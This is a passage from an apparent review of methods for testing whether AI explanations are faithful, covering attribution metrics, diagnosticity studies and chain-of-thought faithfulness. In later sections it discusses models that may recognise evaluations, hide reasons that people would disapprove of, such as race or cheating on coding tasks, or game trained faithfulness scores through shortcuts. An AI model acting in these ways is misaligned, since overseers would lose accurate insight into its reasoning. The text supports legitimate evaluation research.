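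The two deletion orders ranked the methods in roughly opposite ways. Gradient × input and SHAP did best when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first. When the lowest-scoring pixels were deleted first, gradient × input came last, and the best scores went to the edge detector, which has no access to the network, and the attribution method deep Taylor decomposition. Both give low scores to large patches of plain colour, and deleting those does the network little harm. When the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, the best method also depended on the replacement colour. It was gradient × input if deleted pixels became the average colour and SHAP if they became random colours.

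Tomsett and colleagues also ranked the methods separately for each image and measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods from one image to the next. A score of 1 means identical rankings for every image, 0 means random rankings, and researchers often treat scores below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest score was 0.48, or 0.37 with the edge detector excluded. An average over 10,000 images can therefore look precise and still be a poor guide to which method explains the next image best. The study tested only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

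### Diagnosticity

A reliable metric can still be useless. One that scored explanations by their length would give the same result every time. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, therefore tested metrics on pairs of attributions in which one was almost certainly more faithful. A metric's diagnosticity is

D = P(the metric scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

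They took u from attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, and generated v by giving every word a random score between 0 and 1. A real attribution could occasionally be worse than random numbers, but they proved that if the chance of this is below ε for every pair, the resulting error in D is also below ε.

They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text collections and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). Four of their six metrics show the range of the average results:

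| What the metric measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's probability when the top words are removed | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Fall in the answer's probability when only the top words are kept | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Even the best metric failed to score a real attribution above random numbers about a quarter of the time. Removing a single word changes the answer in at most 14% of cases, so most pairs are ties on the last metric. Ties count as failures, which is why its success rate is far below 50%.

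A metric that can tell an attribution from random numbers may still be unable to rank two serious attributions. For one sentence from a film review, the metric that keeps only the top words ranked LIME last of four methods, and the one that counts removed words ranked it first. Small changes to a metric matter too. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adapted two deletion metrics to account for the size of each word's score. Diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for one and from 0.349 to 0.462 for the other. Diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods.

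### Why random text is a poor control

Random scores have the same form as a real attribution, so a metric has to use the model to tell them apart. Random words don't have the form of an explanation, so a metric could reject them because they are ungrammatical, or because they are out of distribution and disturb the model, and still get a perfect score for diagnosticity. A fluent explanation picked at random is also a poor baseline, because it might be true. If an evaluator matched the toy patient with an explanation written for someone else, that explanation could easily cite age.

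Another way to make an unfaithful explanation is to withhold information from the model that writes it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) did this with a classifier that judged whether a sentence fitted a photograph. A separate language model wrote explanations from the photograph, the sentence and the classifier's answer together, or from only one of them. Explanations written from the answer alone can't reflect how the classifier used the photograph, so they should score worse.

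The leakage-adjusted score did the opposite, averaging 0.068 for explanations written from the answer alone and 0.047 for those written from everything. An explanation written to fit an answer tends to give it away, and the adjustment evidently didn't remove that advantage. Sia and colleagues' own metric uses the explanation to rewrite the sentence, then checks whether the classifier's new answer follows logically. It gave the two kinds of explanation −0.245 and 0.126 respectively, which is the right order. But Sia and colleagues designed both the metric and the test used to validate it, and even the fully informed writer was a separate model that might have misdescribed the classifier.

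### Causal diagnosticity

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create the known difference by editing the model that answers the question. Their method, causal diagnosticity, has five steps:

1. Choose a question, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Edit the model in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. One version learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer no.
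3. Write an explanation to match each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer."
4. Take one version, say the researcher version, and have the metric score both explanations for it.
5. Repeat for many questions and count how often the matching explanation gets the higher score.

Both explanations are fluent, support the same answer and have nearly the same wording, so style gives a metric little to go on. In symbols, the score is

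D = (1/N) Σ 1[F(matching explanation) > F(other explanation)]

where F is the metric, N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

In the main experiments, the edit was just a sentence in the prompt that stated the new fact and told the model to use it. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights. Besides fact checking, they used three other tasks:

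- **Analogies.** A model that completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___" may rely on both cities being capitals, or only on each being in its country. Giving France a different capital leaves only the second reason.
- **Object counting.** Two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The total is still two if the edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
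- **Multi-step reasoning.** One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The edits change Genghis Khan's sixteen children to seven or eleven, both still more than Caesar's three.

They tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma. CC-SHAP, which compares the input's contributions to the answer and to the explanation, has two rows because it applies to both kinds of explanation.

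| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
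| Added mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five, but its best score was only 0.609. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-step reasoning.

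### Ties and binary scores

Simulatability and word insertion score near zero because they almost always produce ties, which the formula counts as failures. The low scores don't mean that these metrics favour unfaithful explanations. Suppose a metric ties on 95 of 100 pairs, gets four right and one wrong. Its diagnosticity is 0.04. It would be 0.515 if each tie counted as half a success, and the metric is right on 80% of the pairs it can separate.

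The experiment's design makes ties almost certain for both metrics. Simulatability measured whether an observer could predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations point to the same answer. Word insertion checks whether an explanation mentions a random word added to the question, and explanations written before the word was added almost never do. These results therefore don't count against simulatability on counterfactual inputs, where "researcher" and "lawyer" could lead to different predictions.

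A baseline of 0.5 is also wrong for a metric that gives only a pass or a fail. If such a metric passed explanations at random with probability p, it would pass the matching explanation and fail the other with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

Four of the metrics have both a binary version, which checks whether the answer changes, and a continuous one, which measures the change in its probability. On fact checking with Qwen, the two versions scored:

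| Metric | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.008 | 0.824 |
| Truncation | 0.030 | 0.752 |
| Added mistake | 0.074 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrase | 0.278 | 0.561 |

The continuous versions did better on all four tasks. They can separate explanations that leave the answer unchanged but shift its probability, so they are the better choice where the evaluator can see probabilities. However, they don't always rank those explanations correctly, as the added-mistake metric gained 0.419 but still did no better than guessing.

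### Did the edits work?

A metric can't detect a difference that the edits failed to create, so Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. The share was close to 100% for fact checking but below 50% for analogies, perhaps because a sentence in a prompt can't easily override a fact as familiar as the capital of France. This check can miss successful edits, because "The capital of France is Paris" would still be a probable sentence after one. Comparing each sentence's probability before and after the edit would be more informative.

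The analogy results, including CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemma, deserve little weight because a metric could score close to 0 or 1 by responding to sentence patterns without detecting the edit. The explanations about capitals all share one sentence pattern, and those about cities share another.

The best result on fact checking, 0.824 for filler tokens, is also fragile. With Qwen, it fell to 0.459 when the edit changed the model's weights and to 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations. In a separate experiment on model size, the chat-trained version of the same Qwen model scored 0.299, close to the 0.280 scored by Gemma, which was also chat-trained. The apparent difference between the two model families may therefore come from chat training.

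Scores as low as 0.280 are too far below 0.5 to come from guessing. One possible reason is that the answer's probability changes little when the removed explanation only repeats the prompt, which already states that Rihanna is a researcher. An explanation that calls her a lawyer contradicts the prompt and may disrupt the model's prediction, so removing it would change the probability more. Since the metric counts a larger change as a sign of faithfulness, it would favour the wrong explanation.

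Zaman and Srivastava report that the two editing methods agree closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' scores on fact checking. But two metrics score near zero under both methods, and without them the correlation of the remaining six scores is −0.37. Six scores are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show no sign of agreement.

Most of the tests used prewritten explanations and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the metrics were also tested on chat-trained Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, the Paraphrasing metric improved on object counting, from 0.741 to 0.936, but fell on analogies, from 0.711 to 0.396.

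### Other sources of known answers

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoid editing by using tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, counting ties as half. Most metrics scored close to 0.5 and did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains reached 0.70, and the best for single steps, a different metric, reached 0.59. Neither did well in the other's setting, and both needed a lot of compute.

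Other researchers use human judgement as the reference. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains more than 1,000 chains of thought that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested metrics against these labels. A metric that removes one step at a time and measures the change in the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.349, so it tended to give unfaithful reasoning the higher score. A model that has really solved a problem can often work out a missing step again, which may be why faithful reasoning scored lower.

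Treating every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Among chains with wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the reasoning, did better, scoring 0.830 on chains with right answers and 0.679 on chains with wrong ones.

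The judge's success is hard to interpret. The experts and the judge read the text but could not see what the model had computed, so they may agree about which reasoning looks plausible. The failure of the step-removal metric is more convincing because Angdembay and colleagues found it again on chains where a hint they had planted in the prompt had changed the answer.

### Correlations between metrics

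Without known answers, researchers often compare a new metric with older ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that finds internal features active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, removes them, and measures the fall in the answer's probability. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic questions, its correlation was about 0.10 with the metrics that corrupt the reasoning, 0.25 with the unlearning method and 0.30 with a metric that compares the model's internal circuits with its written reasoning. A higher score on that last metric means less faithful reasoning, so the 0.30 indicates disagreement unless Wang and colleagues reversed the score first.

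They consider low correlations natural because the metrics test different properties. That may be right, since an answer can depend on knowledge without depending on the sentence that expresses it. But noise has the same effect. In psychological testing, the expected correlation between two measures is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two metrics have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 between them appears as 0.29. Researchers can't tell whether a low correlation means that the metrics measure different properties or that the measurements are noisy, unless they also report how well each metric agrees with itself when they repeat it.

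*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to score well on one metric and checked whether their scores on others also rose. Among the metrics that corrupt the reasoning, training on one raised another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Half would have risen by chance if the metrics were unrelated, so they are related, but too weakly to be interchangeable. Training on the unlearning metric raised the text-based metrics more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. A developer who reports a gain on the metric used in training should therefore report other metrics as well.

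### Validating a metric before use

An evaluator can combine these methods into a check on the model and task of interest:

1. **Plant two reasons for the same answer.** Fine-tune or prompt two versions of the model so that they decide alike for different reasons. For a diagnosis model, one could rely on age and the other on cholesterol, and the test patients would have both risk factors.
2. **Check the edits through behaviour.** Ask about patients with only one of the factors, where the versions should disagree. Discard any pair for which they don't.
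3. **Match the explanations.** Make them equal in length and style, and have both support the same answer. Include some that the model wrote itself, after checking that they mention the planted reason.
4. **Score both explanations with both versions.** The metric should change its preference when the version changes.
5. **Report correct rankings, wrong rankings and ties separately.** If a single number is necessary, count each tie as half.
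6. **Repeat the test with different settings.** Try another replacement for deleted text, another helper model and another random seed.
7. **Compare the metric with simple alternatives.** These include the length of the explanation, how probable the model finds it and, for naturally occurring explanations, whether the answer is right.

The fourth step catches metrics that respond only to the text. Suppose one metric detects the planted reason and another just gives higher scores to sentences about age:

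| Correct rankings | Age version | Cholesterol version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric that detects the reason | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Metric that favours sentences about age | 90% | 10% | 50% |

An evaluator who tested only the age version would choose the wrong metric.

The sixth step matters even for a task as simple as detecting whether an explanation mentions a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared a keyword search, a search followed by a language model, and a separate language-model judge. Young concluded that a single faithfulness percentage isn't an objective property of a model.

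With more pairs, the check can detect a smaller advantage over chance. With 200 independent pairs and no ties, a metric performing at chance will score between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 0.53. Zaman and Srivastava used 200 multi-step questions, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.560 on that task is consistent with chance.

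## Problems that attribution maps did not have

Computing a saliency map leaves the network and its prediction unchanged. Asking a language model to explain itself adds text to its prompt, and the reply depends on how developers trained it to explain things. Even a validated metric can therefore mislead an evaluator who treats a self-explanation as an outside measurement of the model.

### Asking for reasons can change the answer

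*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* found that ChatGPT judged film reviews less accurately when it also had to score every word, especially when the scores came before the answer. When the prompt asked only for the few most important words, accuracy was 83% with the answer first and 80% with the words first, compared with 92% with no explanation. Putting the answer first doesn't fully prevent the drop, because one prompt asked for both, so the model had read the request for an explanation before it answered. The test used only 100 sentences, so the three-point gap between the two orders could be chance.

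Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured changed choices instead of accuracy. Three models played the part of American residents and said whether they supported affordable housing near their homes. They gave only a choice, a choice and then a reason, or a reason and then a choice. The table shows how many of 360 choices differed from the choice given without a reason:

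| Model | Reason after the choice | Reason before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Each choice was a separate random sample, so some choices would have changed anyway. When the reason came first, sampling could explain much of the change for Phi, but the small figures in the middle column suggest that it explains little of the change for Qwen and Gemma.

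These changes can cancel out in an average. Phi's average support moved by only 0.01 on a four-point scale, because 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. In their stated reasons, the models also mentioned distance 14 to 34 percentage points more often when the reason came first.

The effect also appears in models that read images. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whether a sentence matched a photograph. On sentences that contradicted the photograph, its F1 score was 52.1% when it gave the answer first and 79.2% when it gave the explanation first, and only 58.1% of its answers were the same in both orders. Fine-tuning on examples with explanations raised that share to 93.5%.

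Liang and colleagues treat a large difference between answering first and explaining first as a sign that the explanations are detached from the model's decisions. But reasoning written first is meant to influence the answer, so a difference may equally show that the answer depends on it. Matching answers are also weak evidence that the explanations reflect the model's decisions. On one image-matching task, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right only 0.8% of the time, apparently because it nearly always chose the first image.

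An evaluator should get the answer and explanation in the same order as the deployed system produces them, both for the original input and for every counterfactual. If the system normally answers without explaining, the evaluator can record the answer and then ask for reasons in a second message, so that the request can't affect the answer. If the explanation has to come from a different prompt, the evaluator should check that this prompt produces the same answers as the deployed system. If the answers match on only 700 of 1,000 questions, the other 300 explanations are for answers the deployed system did not give, so the evaluator should leave them out of the score and report how many there were.

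### Reasons that are not in the input

A saliency map can only assign importance to parts of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that free-text explanations may also contain information from outside the input. Liang and colleagues describe a photograph of a cake with the number 30 on it. Inferring that someone is celebrating a thirtieth birthday requires the knowledge that numbers on cakes usually give a person's age. An evaluator can't erase this knowledge the way they can erase the number.

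An evaluator can still test a stated reason by checking what it predicts. If a model cites background knowledge, such as the usual meaning of a number on a birthday cake, the evaluator can add a sentence to the prompt that gives the number another meaning, such as "This bakery writes the order number on every cake." If the model relied on the usual meaning, it should become less sure about the birthday.

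If a model's explanation cites a rule, the evaluator can check whether the model follows that rule in other cases. For example, if the explanation is that the model treats every patient over 65 as high risk, the evaluator can give it otherwise identical patients aged 64 and 66. Explanations that cite a goal can be tested by changing the stakes. Suppose the explanation for a positive diagnosis is that missing heart disease is worse than a false alarm. The evaluator can add to the prompt that a positive diagnosis leads straight to dangerous surgery, and check whether the model then gives that diagnosis less often in borderline cases.

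These edits add information, so a changed answer is weaker evidence than it looks. A model might follow the sentence about the bakery even if it originally based its answer, "birthday", on the candles. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model may discount the new sentence. A useful control is to add the same sentence when the model has given a different reason for the same answer. If the answer changes just as often, the test isn't detecting whether the model used its stated reason.

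### Developers train the explanations

A language model learns to write explanations in the same training that teaches it to answer, and much of that training rewards text that people like. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this training therefore favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. In contrast, training a network does not change the formula behind an attribution method, although a developer could still train the network to produce misleading maps.

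*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) provides some evidence for this. When a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Another experiment suggested that reward models, which score responses during training, make explanations less faithful. This may partly explain the gap.

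Researchers have also begun to train models on faithfulness scores directly. Cheah and colleagues did so in July 2026 with a reward based on the correlation between whether an inserted phrase changes the decision and whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Insert a random word, or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and record whether it changes the model's decision.
2. Show the model the altered question and its new decision, and sample 16 explanations.
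3. Give a reward of 1 to each explanation that mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that made no difference, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model to make the better-rewarded explanations more likely.

Half of the insertions were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn an average reward of 0.5.

With random words inserted, the correlation between mention and influence rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen 3 8B. With opinions inserted, it rose to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree about 83% of the time. On sets of questions not used in training, the highest correlation was 0.691. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was much weaker. After training on random words, Llama's correlation on opinions was 0.178,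 or about 59% agreement. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred from opinions to random words.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, Cheah and colleagues report the same three top values, 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691, for a separate experiment that taught models to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their decision, so one set may be a mistake. Second, they recorded which insertions were influential before training and did not repeat the measurement afterwards. The paper says in one place that the final scores are based on the trained model's decisions, and in another that they are based on the original model's. If the second description is right, the scores partly measure how well the trained model describes the original model.

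### Training on targets from an attribution method

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, used supervised examples instead of rewards. The researchers replaced the words of a text with a redaction marker, one at a time, to find the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then trained two versions of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, to name that word, redact it, or replace it with a word that would change the answer.

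The table shows how often the resulting edit changed the answer of the 13-billion-parameter version, before and after training:

| Explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redact the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

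Across both versions, the rate rose in 15 of 18 settings. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations had little effect or made things worse in most settings, so extra practice at the task doesn't explain the gains.

Some of the percentages are low partly because redacting a single word often cannot change the model's answer. On a sample of tweets, redacting the most influential word changed the original model's answer 30.4% of the time. The tweets had only two labels, so redacting any other single word could not have changed the answer more often. After training, the model's 25.5% was close to that limit.

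The gains transferred consistently to new tasks only when the model named the word. Training on tweets raised the score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on headlines. On tweets the model often named words like "hate" and "love", but on headlines it named "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks", so it was not just repeating words from the tweets. Learning to name words also helped the model redact and replace them.

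However, for at least the first two kinds of explanation, the targets and the test used the same redaction marker. A model could have learned to predict the effect of a gap in the text, which is only one way to define a word's importance.

### Does a trained score still measure faithfulness?

A score can rise because explanations became more faithful or because the model learned a shortcut that raises it. Cheah and colleagues checked for two shortcuts, shortening explanations and copying more of the question. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, but true mentions did not come from more copying.

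A less obvious shortcut is possible with opinions. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 questions that contain a teacher's opinion:

| | Answer matches the teacher's | Answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed the decision | 95 | 5 |
| Opinion made no difference | 25 | 75 |

A model could mention the teacher whenever its answer matched the teacher's. The correlation would be

(95 × 75 − 5 × 25) / √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80) = 7,000 / 9,798 ≈ 0.71

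This score is higher than any in the experiment, yet anyone who can read the question and the answer could apply the rule. The rule would also work on new questions but not on random words, which is roughly how the trained models' scores transferred. That doesn't prove that the models learned the rule, but an evaluator can check by looking only at the 120 cases in which the answers match. A model that can detect what influenced it should mention the teacher more often in the 95 influenced cases than in the other 25, whereas a model following the rule would mention the teacher in all 120.

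Siegel and colleagues formally define a score as gameable up to a certain value if a model can reach that value when its mentions are statistically unrelated to influence. The original word-insertion test is gameable up to a perfect score, the correlation only up to 0, and F-AUROC only up to 0.5, its lowest value. But this definition does not cover the teacher rule, because matching the teacher's answer is statistically related to being influenced. Siegel and colleagues also warn that models could learn other strategies, such as mentioning only adjectives and adverbs when the test inserts no other words.

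A trained score therefore needs support from tests that the training did not use:

| Held-out test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Plant a new kind of cause, such as a detail about the applicant | The model learned to report one type of phrase |
| Replace influential words naturally instead of redacting them | The model learned the effect of the marker |
| Train a different model on the same explanations | An outsider could learn the explanations equally well |
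| Change the model's decisions through further training | The explanations still describe the old decisions |
| Have observers predict answers to new inputs | The explanations mention the right word but tell the reader little |

In one experiment with the outsider control, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a trained Qwen model predicted the effects of interventions on itself better than a trained Llama model predicted those same effects. The fourth test is based on one by Guo and colleagues, whose models gave explanations that matched their new behaviour only when training penalised drift from their old behaviour. Even a penalty weight of about 0.005 was enough, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that explanations will match new behaviour without a penalty.

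### Models that recognise a test

An attribution method applies the same formula to every image, even if the network responds differently to strange inputs. But a language model might write more candid explanations when a prompt resembles a faithfulness test. In system cards, the documents that describe how they tested new models, AI companies now report signs that some models can tell evaluations from ordinary use.

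Standard tests are easy for models to recognise. Users rarely write anything like a multiple-choice question with an answer hidden in its metadata, and published examples can end up in training data. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that artificial inputs may contain patterns that models can exploit to pass a test without revealing their reasons.

Suppose a model mentions a hint that influenced its answer in 60% of benchmark questions, but in only 30% of ordinary emails containing the same hint. The model may recognise the benchmark questions as a test, but people also expect less explanation in an email. To separate these two causes, the evaluator can use the same wording to ask for an explanation in both settings, and change one sign of testing at a time, such as the lettered options. Hints drawn from real conversations, such as a customer mentioning what another adviser recommended,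 are harder to recognise as tests.

Siegel and colleagues worry that a model trained for both faithfulness and human approval could explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. An average over harmless questions would miss this, so evaluators should report separate results for causes that a model might be discouraged from admitting, such as an applicant's race or a way to cheat on a coding task. If a model reports a harmless word but not an equally influential mention of race, an average over both overstates its faithfulness about race.

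### Persuasive explanations

Fluent explanations can make people feel that they understand a model better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. On questions written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

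That experiment tested predictions, not whether people accepted wrong answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. If a model makes a wrong diagnosis because it relies too much on age, an accurate account of that reasoning may convince a doctor who makes the same mistake.

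Krishna and colleagues found that saliency maps can also appeal to people's intuition. But a map contains no argument for the answer, and in the later user study by Adebayo and colleagues, maps made people slightly more cautious about classifiers that relied on a shortcut. Those participants rated whether to recommend a model, while the 28 people rated confidence in their own predictions, so we can't tell from the two results how much more persuasive prose is. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people see either a map or a text for the same decision.

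Evaluators should measure people's judgements of right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users decide which to accept:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82% |

The overall figure improves, but users catch 4 errors instead of 10. In medicine, the 6 extra errors they miss could easily matter more than the 8 extra correct answers they accept.

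### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a July 2026 position paper that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models, because the three assumptions behind the tests fail. A model's answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may still name a review's sentiment after every word of praise or blame has been removed.

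The paper also proposes judging explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. An experiment would compare the accuracy, confidence, time and workload of doctors who received these explanations with those of doctors who did not. The paper suggests such experiments but does not run any.

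Part of the objection concerns poor practice more than the tests themselves. Researchers can repeat runs to measure how much a model's answers vary, and mask the whole input to check whether a deletion test can work at all. Mayne and colleagues' study of Normalized Simulatability Gain gives a stronger reply, because it used real records instead of texts with gaps. Explanations helped in all but one of the 90 model-observer pairings. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss this kind of test because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

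The reply is incomplete because most of those gains also appeared with another model's explanations, and because the observers were language models. The 28 people gained only two percentage points, on a different task. A predictive score from language-model observers is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help a person.

Usefulness can't replace faithfulness either. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That is true when someone needs to know why a model made a decision, but it is too strong for their example of the doctor, who can check an argument about chest pain against the patient's record. The argument may be sound even if the model relied on something else.

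A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, needs a true statement about the lender's model, and good general advice about credit is no substitute. If the explanation is that a higher income would have led to approval, the applicant may spend a year trying to earn more. The lender can test both the faithfulness and the usefulness of this explanation by running the application again with the higher income and seeing whether the model approves it.
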